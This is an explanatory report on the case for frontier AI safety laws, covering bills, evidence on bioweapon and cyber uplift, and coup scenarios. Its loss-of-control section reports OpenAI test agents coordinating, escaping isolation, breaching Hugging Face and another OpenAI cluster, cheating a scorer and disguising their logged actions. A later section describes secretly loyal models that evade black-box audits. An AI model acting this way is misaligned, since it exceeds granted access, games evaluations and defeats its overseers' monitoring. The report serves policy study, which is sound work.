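# Catastrophic Risk and the Case Against Unaccountable Private Control of Frontier AI

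## What is the argument, and which laws rest on it?

Frontier AI safety laws place duties on the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to prevent deaths and damage on a very large scale. California enacted the first such American statute in September 2025, according to *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank. New York followed that December, and the Illinois legislature passed its own bill in 2026. The European Union had adopted comparable rules in 2024. By the first week of December 2026, at least four bills or drafts were circulating in Congress, and none had become law.

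The drafters disagree a good deal about what a company should have to do. They share most of the reasoning, though no one document lays it out from start to finish and politicians tend to use whichever piece suits the day. The whole chain runs like this:

1. Frontier models could contribute to mass harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by carrying out a cyberattack.
2. A few private developers control these models. The people in charge might abuse that control, and even if they never do, there is a problem of legitimacy: they set a level of risk for a public that never agreed to it.
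3. Promises, competition and lawsuits do not make developers careful enough.
4. Some harms cannot be undone, so a remedy that comes after the event comes too late.
5. The law should therefore impose duties on developers before they deploy a model, and have outsiders check the work.

Parts of the argument are factual. Researchers can test whether a model gives useful help to a person building a weapon, and anyone can look up whether a company kept its past promises. Experiments cannot settle other parts. If a company's engineers honestly estimate a one-in-a-thousand chance that their product causes a disaster, somebody still has to decide whether that risk is acceptable, and claim 2 is that the company should not make that decision. A slogan version of the claim appears in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026): "we cannot let a handful of Big Tech CEOs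 write their own rules."

Readers can accept some of these claims and reject others, which matters for judging the rebuttals. Someone who finds it far-fetched that an executive would use AI to seize power can still want safety tests before release, because a model that helps a terrorist is dangerous even if its maker means well. Someone else might accept every danger and still oppose a new regulator, believing that the threat of ruinous lawsuits will make companies take care without one. Advocates need the claims about weak incentives and irreversible harm to answer that objection. If either claim fails badly, the case for acting before deployment is much weaker, even if the models are as dangerous as advocates fear.

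The argument for outside checks is that a developer has a financial stake in the result. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and international rules by the think tank CSIS, quotes Yoshua Bengio as saying that companies should not "grade their own homework." Bengio is a pioneer of deep learning who helped write the EU's code of practice for these models. Rep. Erin Houchin, a Republican, made a similar point in July 2026, days after an AI system broke out of its developer's testing environment. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Trahan, she said that such incidents "shouldn't stay behind closed doors."

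However, "duties" can mean anything from publishing a safety plan to waiting for a government licence, and evidence that justifies the first may fall well short of justifying the second. One of the federal bills would also permanently ban some kinds of AI. This goes beyond claim 5, so a person could accept all five claims and still oppose the ban.

### Frontier models, weights and deployment

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Legislators wanted something they could measure, so most American laws and bills identify these models by the amount of computation used to train them. The threshold is more than 10^26 operations, each a simple piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. Ten thousand chips, each performing a quadrillion operations a second, would need just under four months to reach it. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER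 Act* (2026), the leading federal bill of that summer, the count includes later rounds of training as well as the original run. The model must also be a "foundation model," meaning that it was trained on broad data and can be adapted to many different tasks.

According to CSIS, only a handful of firms have the computing resources, expertise and fundraising ability to keep increasing the size and capability of models. This concentration is the main factual basis for claim 2.

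Lawmakers know that computation is a rough proxy for danger. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier bill, he objected that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the expensive ones. The EU's heaviest duties start at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and its AI Office can also designate smaller models directly. The lower threshold covers far more models. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above the American threshold in May 2026 and about fifteen more between the two.

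Training a model means adjusting an enormous set of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. Many developers keep their weights secret, while others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Publication is hard to reverse because the developer cannot delete copies from other people's machines. Theft is hard to reverse for much the same reason, and the FRONTIER Act would require developers to report unauthorised access to weights as a "critical safety incident".

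Deployment means making a model available for use. External deployment gives customers access through an app, a paid connection to the developer's servers, or published weights. Internal deployment is use within the developer, for instance when its researchers have the model write code and run experiments. In the U.S. House of Representatives bill, "deploy" means only supplying a model to third parties, and it excludes access whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The bill would address internal use separately, by requiring a large developer's published safety plan to cover how it decides whether to use a model in-house.

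One reason to regulate what a company does on its own computers is that customers may not be getting the strongest models. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides' *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the most advanced systems at the largest labs "are not always the ones the public sees." The press release also describes a system that escaped its testing environment during an internal evaluation and compromised another company's systems. A legal duty that begins only when a model is released to the public would come too late for an accident like that.

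### What counts as a catastrophe

The American laws and bills define the harm they aim at in closely similar terms. In the July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident. Developing, storing, using and deploying the model all count. The incident must also involve the model in one of these ways:

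- It provides help that is not publicly available towards developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight, and what it does is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

California's threshold is almost identical, at 50 or more people or at least $1 billion. The European definition of a "serious incident" is far wider. According to CSIS, it includes the death of one person, violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to the environment.

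Under the American definition, a fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes risks from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, and from lawful activity of the federal government. Because the harm must come from a single incident, twenty thousand separate frauds of $100,000 each would probably fall outside the definition, even though they would cost $2 billion in total. A seizure of power that injured few people and broke little would probably fall outside it too, which is awkward because that is one of the abuses raised in claim 2. By contrast, the ban proposed by Sanders and Casar would cover any system that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government," according to their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

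The billion-dollar figure is only the law's threshold, and damage of that size is too small to support the argument by itself. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing exactly $1 billion of damage has an expected loss of $1 million a year. That is a small sum for a developer in the FRONTIER Act's top tier, which has spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. The argument therefore requires accidents that are much more likely or much worse, and some advocates plainly expect worse. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the ban in a personal capacity, said that the "most likely outcome" of the current path is "an existential catastrophe for humanity" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

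### The laws and bills

In the United States, legislation based on this argument began with SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and a year later signed Wiener's much lighter successor, SB 53. New York's RAISE Act also became lighter, losing a requirement for outside evaluation before the state's governor signed it. Illinois legislators kept the outside evaluation requirement in their bill.

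Congress was at first more interested in blocking state rules than in passing its own, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes draft legislation that Reps. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. The draft borrowed heavily from the state laws, but it would also have overridden, for three years, state laws on the development of AI models. This override, known as preemption, split people who otherwise wanted federal rules. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) judged the draft the best federal framework so far but harmful on balance because of its effect on the states.

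The draft's frontier-model provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and colleagues proposed on 23 July (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). That version still contained a preemption clause, and the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois statutes as its targets. By December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the FRONTIER Act had been revised and two new and stronger bills, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act, had been proposed. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

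The White House had also acted. Hashim and colleagues treat government approval before release, the central provision of the MONITOR Act, as in effect the administration's existing practice. They also report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The bills would make such arrangements law.

| Law or bill | In a phrase | Status on 6 December 2026 | Source |
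|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Safety duties before training, shutdown capability | Dead: the governor vetoed it in September 2024 | CSIS |
| SB 53 (California) | Published safety plans and pre-release reports | Law: the governor signed it on 29 September 2025 | Future of Privacy Forum |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Similar to SB 53 | Law: the governor signed it in December 2025 | CSIS |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Similar, with mandatory outside audits | On the FRONTIER Act sponsors' list of state statutes; passed in 2026 | Office of Rep. Trahan |
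| EU rules for general-purpose models | Risk assessment, incident reports, cybersecurity | Law: part of the AI Act of 2024, with a voluntary code of practice | CSIS |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Licensed outside evaluators, emergency orders | Pending: sponsors proposed it on 23 July 2026 and a revised version exists | Hashim and colleagues |
| SAFE AI Act | Federal evaluations, power to block dangerous models | Discussion draft, new in early December 2026 | Hashim and colleagues |
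| MONITOR Act | Federal approval before release | Pending: Sen. Adam Schiff's bill, new in early December 2026 | Hashim and colleagues |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Permanent ban, plus a pause on advanced development | Pending: sponsors unveiled it on 23 September 2026 | Cappelletti |

Supporters of laws like these include AI-safety groups, lawmakers from both parties and some employees of the leading labs. Company heads such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman also support oversight, at least in general terms. Opponents of particular measures include AI companies that fought SB 1047, critics who expect the rules to burden developers and slow innovation, and President Donald Trump, who in September 2026 was resisting calls for greater government oversight, according to Cappelletti.

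## How could an AI model cause a catastrophe, and what is the evidence?

The American bills list three ways a model could cause mass harm: by helping with weapons, by committing cyberattacks or other serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, and by escaping control. Each takes several steps, and all of them must happen for there to be a catastrophe. Researchers have carefully tested some of the early steps, but they cannot safely test the last ones, so beliefs about those rest on inference.

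### Help with weapons

Most research in this area is about biology. A nuclear bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which advice alone cannot supply, and a chemical weapon mainly harms people near the release. An infectious disease can spread from person to person, so a small group could in principle start an epidemic that kills millions. The fear is that such groups have so far lacked the expertise to do this, and that AI models will now provide it.

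For an AI model to contribute to mass death from disease, someone must want to cause it, get useful guidance from the model, obtain materials and a laboratory, do the laboratory work correctly, and release a disease that spreads faster than health authorities can contain it. The best evidence is on whether models can give useful guidance. In 2025, a leading model outscored 94% of expert virologists on a test of practical problem-solving in virology.

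That knowledge is more dangerous if beginners can use it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave eight sets of biology problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. The participants worked at a computer, either with several AI models or with only the internet. Ten participants, who had no science background, alternated between the two. People were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Most also reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models, despite the safeguards.

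The novices with AI scored higher than experts without it on three of the four tests that both groups took. This comparison may overstate the novices' advantage, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question while the novices had ample time. But the models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so a more skilful user could probably have got better results.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory work, which is a different skill from answering questions about it. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people, mostly undergraduates with minimal laboratory experience, worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic,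 Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Using a harmless virus, both groups attempted five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques, and the people who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

The main result was null. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five people without it (6.6%).

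AI did seem to help with parts of the work. On the task of keeping human cells alive, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on that task, and at almost every intermediate step across the tasks, more of its members got that far. But the models frequently gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials in a harder task. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

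The trial was too small to settle the question because far fewer people finished the core tasks than the researchers had planned for. With so few successes, it would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of completing those tasks. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.6. A modest benefit is therefore likely and a very large one is doubtful, at least for these people and models. Subject specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to finish the core tasks. They were wrong, which is a reason to be wary of expert intuition about how much AI helps beginners.

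The comparison with the internet also matters legally because the FRONTIER Act counts only help that is not publicly available. The trial found no clear advantage from AI over search engines and videos in finishing the work.

Hong and colleagues' trial left out several steps in making a weapon, including obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the separate tasks into one project. It therefore does not show that a novice could make a weapon, with or without AI. The trial also did not include trained biologists, who would be better at noticing a model's mistakes. The newest model in the trial came out in August 2025, and the researchers warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

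Developers have treated the risk as a real possibility. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards after tests had not ruled out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That is weaker than a finding that they could. According to Inside Privacy, a law-firm blog, the report describes substantial uncertainty about how much the models increase real-world risk, given the practical barriers to making such weapons.

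Other scientists sound more alarmed. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports that in April 2026 participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of expert meetings, warned that AI's growing ability in tasks such as pathogen design is reducing the expertise needed for misuse. Even with better designs, an attacker would still have to do the laboratory work at which most of the novices failed, but the designs could make a competent attacker more dangerous.

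Some of the danger may also come from models that the American bills do not cover. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to rank AI risks, and one anonymous participant warned of "massive" risks from specialised biology models if they advance. A developer might train such a model with far fewer than 10^26 operations.

### Cyberattacks and other crimes

Most of the evidence on this route concerns hacking. Hacking is also an obvious way for software to commit some of the other crimes the bills list, such as stealing money or holding a hospital's records to ransom.

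A hacker usually needs to find a flaw in software and then write an exploit, which is code or input that takes advantage of it. To cause mass harm, the hacker must also get past the defences of an important system, such as a hospital network or an electricity grid, and do severe damage before anyone can repair it.

The ability to write exploits is the part of this chain with the best evidence. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered dangerous enough to restrict to selected organisations. Sceptics suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines the results of about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of them tests of exploit writing, into a single scale. On that scale, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months,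 and even a three-month lead would be a real jump.

It is less clear whether the model was much better at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded across 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million of free usage to the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much usage. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it worked better than the AI tools already used on the code. Epoch AI concluded that the model's main advantages in this area were raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

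The difference between finding flaws and writing exploits matters because defenders can repair the flaws they find. Writing an exploit is closer to an attack, although it also helps defenders check whether a suspected flaw is real. Epoch AI expects that if models with these abilities were widely available, organisations would have to repair software much faster to avoid a big rise in successful attacks.

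An attacker must then get through a whole network. The British AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. On one simulated network, Mythos Preview completed the entire attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it. But the institute could not determine whether the model could meaningfully attack well-defended systems, according to Quinn, a reporter for the technology site Digit.

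Criminals and governments have already begun to use AI in real attacks. Bengio and colleagues cite security analyses by AI companies that found malicious actors and state-associated groups using AI tools in their operations. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* describes one example, a series of attacks in late 2025, allegedly by a Chinese state-sponsored group, that used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. People chose the targets in these cases, so the attacks are better evidence of misuse than of models committing crimes by themselves.

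Attackers exploit only a small share of the software flaws that researchers record, so a surge in discoveries is a poor measure of danger, although a single flaw may be enough for an attack.

The step from a break-in to a catastrophe remains unproven. To reach the bills' thresholds, the damage would have to spread widely enough or last long enough even as engineers restored backups and switched to manual controls. Tests of hacking skill do not measure how well a hospital or a power company would cope.

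### Loss of control

A loss of control becomes a catastrophe if a model pursues something its developer did not intend, gets around the barriers meant to contain it, keeps going when people try to stop it, and causes enormous damage. The damage could be part of an attempt to gain power or a side effect of some other goal. An incident in July 2026 is strong evidence that the first two steps can happen.

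OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The test, called ExploitGym, consists of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a real software flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which are running copies of a model that can take actions on a computer, and intended to keep them isolated from the internet and from one another. The main model was a research prototype that the company never meant to release. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a less capable model, also took part. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives this sequence of events:

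- **May:** During training, agents began leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who later handled the security response did not grasp its significance.
- **8 July:** After repairing the affected system, OpenAI restarted its hacking tests. The agents soon regained contact with one another and access to the internet.
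- **10–13 July:** The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion publicly.
- **19 July:** A security alert led OpenAI to investigate. By then agents had also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The company began stopping the tests.
- **20–21 July:** OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, notified the company and made its own role public.

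The attack was large, though nobody had ordered it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

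The damage was much more limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the company's public models and datasets. OpenAI later added that the agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied some private test data into a public dataset. A July update from OpenAI (2026) also reports that the models had used four accounts on four other services without permission. None of this comes close to the thresholds in the bills.

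The agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and many of the agents involved had impossible tasks. Wijk and colleagues examined the agents' messages and reasoning and found that the agents were looking mainly for information about the automated scorer, so that they could make cheating look legitimate. OpenAI's first statement had instead described an attempt to steal the solutions. Many agents already had a way to produce the right answer but expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

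News coverage often used the word "rogue", as in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026). The word is accurate in that the agents acted outside their instructions, but it is misleading if it suggests a revolt, since the published investigations found cheating on a test and no aim of taking power. This finding is only partly reassuring, because the agents gained access, credentials and one another's help as useful means of passing the test, and the same things would be useful for almost any other goal.

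The agents' reasoning also suggests that they had not misunderstood the rules. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, yet over 90% of those active on the shared message board during the main part of the attack joined in, while a few refused. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which let the group achieve things that agents working alone probably could not have.

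The test is a poor guide to how the models would behave for ordinary customers, because OpenAI had asked them to hack and had switched off protections that it uses in its products. When OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual setup and instructions, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also found that its existing monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in if it had been running on these tests. The company therefore already had precautions that would probably have prevented the incident but was not using them, which supports the advocates' view that the law should cover what developers do internally.

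Most of the detailed evidence comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in how the incident was portrayed. Wijk and his two co-authors, from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, provide some independent confirmation. They took no payment and saw more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. However, they spent only six days at the company, concentrated on the week of the attack, and gave OpenAI the right to remove non-public information from their report.

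The incident offers little evidence that people would be unable to stop a model. Activity fell as runs ended, and once OpenAI understood what was happening, it shut down the tests and locked away the prototype's weights. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, METR had earlier assessed four developers and found that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments, in which a model runs without its developer's permission, but could not make them highly robust against shutdown. A loss-of-control catastrophe would still require both that robustness and mass harm.

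### How far do experts agree?

More than 100 experts helped to produce the broadest review, the *International AI Safety Report*, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers to it. According to a summary in AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the February 2026 edition concludes that current systems lack the capabilities for a full loss of control but are improving in relevant areas. Bengio and colleagues write that some AI risks are already causing documented harm, while others are more uncertain but could be severe.

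A newer United Nations panel of 40 scientists and other experts reached a similar view. Its preliminary report, released on 1 July, warned that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's growing capabilities (United Nations, 2026). It found "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions," as Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, reported, and noted that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in does not contradict the February judgment, because a model can break the rules without being able to defeat everyone who tries to stop it. The agreement between the two bodies is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because Yoshua Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other.

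By September the UN panel was warning that safeguards were "unravelling", according to IBTimes UK's *UN-Backed AI Panel Warns Safeguards Are 'Unravelling' After Agents Bypassed Test Controls* (2026). The panel pointed to weaknesses in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and the training of autonomous systems. Developers can improve all of these, so the warning is more direct evidence that better precautions are needed than that a disaster will happen.

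The tests that some lawmakers want before a model's release are becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. The Hugging Face investigation found a version of this problem. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' dataset showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, apparently to fool the automated scorer. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents succeeded in disguising some of those actions, though only on a small scale.

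## Could a few people use advanced AI to seize power?

A developer would want to stop terrorists, hackers and runaway AI agents. But the developer's own leaders could also be a threat, as could the politicians and generals who use its models. If they are, a model that follows their instructions perfectly increases the danger.

The fullest account of this danger is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They argue that AI more capable than human experts could let a very small group, or even one person, take over a country, including an established democracy.

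### Why plotters have needed other people

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but coups are very rare in mature democracies. In episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025), Davidson explains why, using a theory from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Singh argues that soldiers try to be on the winning side because they want to avoid fighting one another, so a coup succeeds when enough of them expect it to. Plotters therefore capture radio stations and announce that they have already won. A few battalions have sometimes been enough, because soldiers who dislike the new rulers cannot safely find out whether their comrades dislike them too. In a mature democracy, soldiers expect one another to stay loyal to the constitution, so the same reasoning leads them to side with the government.

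Plotters who win over the army still need the wider population to cooperate. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed back power after discontent spread through much of society.

An elected leader can take a slower path, filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists until nobody can overrule their decisions. Venezuela is Davidson's main example. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), which reviews research on coups, notes that democracies now erode this way more often than through classic coups. This kind of leader also needs people to run the ministries, arrest opponents and believe the justifications.

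AI could remove that dependence if it can do the work of the soldiers and officials. Davidson told 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, that a country would then no longer need an empowered and healthy population to compete with others. He added that democracy has been the exception in history.

### Open loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

Forethought identifies three things that would make a coup easier. One is an AI workforce that openly obeys an institution's leaders. Suppose tension with a rival country is rising and the military buys robots to replace soldiers. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey his orders. The manufacturer trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. Some of the robots later carry out an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused.

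A leader might be able to seize power without automating the whole army. Davidson told AXRP that having 10% of the machines loyal to the leader could be enough if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. The leader might not have to break the law to acquire the loyal machines. Davidson thinks that robots under one person's command would violate the spirit of the American constitution, but he is not confident that the text forbids them.

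The second danger is a secret loyalty. Kwon and colleagues' *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without its operators, auditors or users being told. Forethought considers executives at AI companies the most likely to create one. An executive who had replaced the engineers with obedient AI could tell that AI to build the loyalty into the next model, which would build it into the one after that. Eventually the military might buy weapons that were secretly loyal to the executive.

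Researchers have built simple models with secret loyalties. Lamerton and Roger's *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes four small models that, in narrow circumstances, encourage users to take extreme and harmful actions in favour of a particular politician. Auditors who could only question the models struggled to detect the loyalty. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a summary of Kwon and colleagues' paper, asking the models directly never worked, even when the auditors knew roughly what kind of loyalty to look for. Inspecting the training data did work. Auditors therefore need much more access than a customer has, and even the training data may not be enough, because models can pick up some traits from examples that look innocent.

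These experiments are still a long way from a coup. The models did a specific thing in specific circumstances, whereas a plotter would want a model that looks for opportunities and makes its own plans. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* stresses this difference, and nobody has yet shown that the broader kind of loyalty is possible. But Dave Banerjee's *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* (2026) describes one of the worrying possibilities in between: a model that notices when it is doing safety research, sabotages the work and passes its loyalty on to its successor.

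A model can also favour its owner without anyone planning it. In July 2025, Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended.

The third danger is that only a few people might have access to the best AI. If everyone had equally good AI, the plotters' opponents could use theirs to resist. Forethought expects the number of leading developers to shrink as costs rise, and the leader to pull further ahead once AI can do AI research. Governments might also merge the developers into one project. Inside each company, fewer employees would need access to the best models as AI took over their work, while a chief executive could demand unrestricted and unmonitored use. The chief executive could then use AI more capable than anyone else's to design weapons, hack into military systems or plan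 a political campaign.

### Which of these abilities exist?

The argument assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, hacking, persuasion, strategy and public administration, and that can control robots capable of replacing soldiers. It also assumes that such AI is cheap to copy. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a company could afford to run millions or billions of copies, if each needs no more computation than a human brain. Forethought also said that models in April 2025 were nowhere near this capable.

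By late 2026, AI had some of these abilities in part. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, showed that hacking had advanced a great deal. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?*, a forum post from the month after the model's announcement, argues that such models reduce the number of people needed to cause targeted disruption. One commenter suggested that the countries most at risk might be those with weak governments, poor civilian control of the army and a few critical computer systems. Disruption is only part of a coup, though, because a new ruler who has shut down a ministry's computers still needs its staff to obey.

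Davidson also recalled early evidence on persuasion, from a Reddit experiment in which AI-written arguments ranked near the top. He expected strategic planning to take longer, because a political plan does not produce the quick, clear feedback that developers use to train models in mathematics and programming.

AI research has changed the most since Forethought published its argument. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI activity each week, and people read about 50 of them. This makes it easier to imagine a model being changed without any employee noticing. But people still set the overall direction and make the most important decisions, such as whether to deploy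 a model.

Military automation is much less advanced. Frontier models already support targeting and serve military personnel on classified networks, according to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, but no country has robots that can replace its soldiers in general.

### How the head of an AI project might do it

One of Forethought's fictional scenarios combines all of these dangers. It begins in 2030, when the US government puts a man named Nathan Reeves in charge of a project to build superintelligent AI.

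| What happens | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| The government merges frontier AI development into one project and gives Reeves broad authority. | No rival developer can check his models, and no official supervises him effectively. |
| Reeves builds an AI that can improve itself and gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. | AI can do the whole job, and neither the staff nor the government stops him. |
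| He fears that the Pentagon will misuse the technology, so he has his AI make all future systems secretly loyal to him. | The AI agrees to help, and each new model inherits the loyalty intact. |
| Outside organisations test the systems and find nothing. | The project is better at hiding a loyalty than anyone else is at finding one. |
| The military deploys drones, tanks and communication networks that secretly obey Reeves. | The military relies on one supplier and has no separate way to switch the machines off. |
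| The President tries to escalate a foreign conflict. Reeves has robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state. | The remaining soldiers, officials and citizens give in. |

Davidson himself has doubts about some of these steps. He told AXRP that somebody with a stored copy of the model and a better test might discover the loyalty years later. He also expects armed forces to use hundreds of specialised AI systems that interact in complicated ways. Secretly controlling all of them might be impossible, especially with contractors and military security staff looking for flaws.

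Reeves works for the government, so his story is an odd illustration of the danger of private control. Forethought describes another scenario in which a company automates AI research and then most other work, raises trillions of dollars and builds factories full of robots. When the government tries to break up the company, its chief executive has the robots build an army of tiny drones and uses them to take over the capital. This plan does not depend on fooling the military, but it requires an enormous industrial expansion that the government fails to stop in time.

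Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that has used its own weapons to stage a coup. He says this is because a manufacturer would need soldiers to operate the weapons and has competitors that supply the same army. A company with robot soldiers and no close competitor would face neither obstacle.

He put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at roughly 10%, a figure he called "very made up." He thought company leaders were quite likely to use AI to gain some extra influence, but he was less sure that one would do something as extreme as planting a secret loyalty, or that the plan would succeed. At one point he suggested a 40% chance for each of two uncertain steps, or 16% for both, but he also wondered whether to add the chances of a company coup and a presidential coup. There is no past case to check these numbers against.

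### Losing power without a coup

Hadshar has since described how power could become extremely concentrated without anyone breaking the law. Today almost everyone has labour to sell, which gives ordinary people leverage over the governments and employers that need their work. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Hadshar argued that people would lose this leverage if AI could do everything of economic value.

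Wealth would also buy more power than it does now. A billionaire who wants a huge project done has to find people with the right skills, persuade them to take part and coordinate them. With AI, the billionaire could pay for more computers and run more copies of the AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that a company or country might turn a temporary lead into a permanent one, for instance by filing patents on an unprecedented scale or influencing regulation.

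The public might not notice a few people seizing power. Hadshar expects events to move so fast that journalists and judges will have to rely on AI to decide what deserves their attention. Whoever controls the AI could influence what those journalists and judges learn. In the future she describes, Americans still vote, but party insiders choose the candidates with the help of biased AI from big technology companies. The candidates compete over how much money the state will hand out, and voters are content because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a small group decides foreign policy and investment.

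Hadshar does not claim that this has begun in earnest. She said that if AI stopped improving, she would expect only the moderate concentration of power that earlier generations have seen. Her account also has to explain why nearly everyone would accept a change that leaves them worse off. Her answer is that previous generations have not reliably come to their senses in time, although AI might help many people to organise.

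Such an arrangement might be hard to reverse. Hadshar pointed out that rival states conquered Nazi Germany and outcompeted the Soviet Union, but a single dominant power would have no rivals. She also thinks AI might enforce bargains between rulers indefinitely, if that proves technically possible.

### Would anyone be able to stop them?

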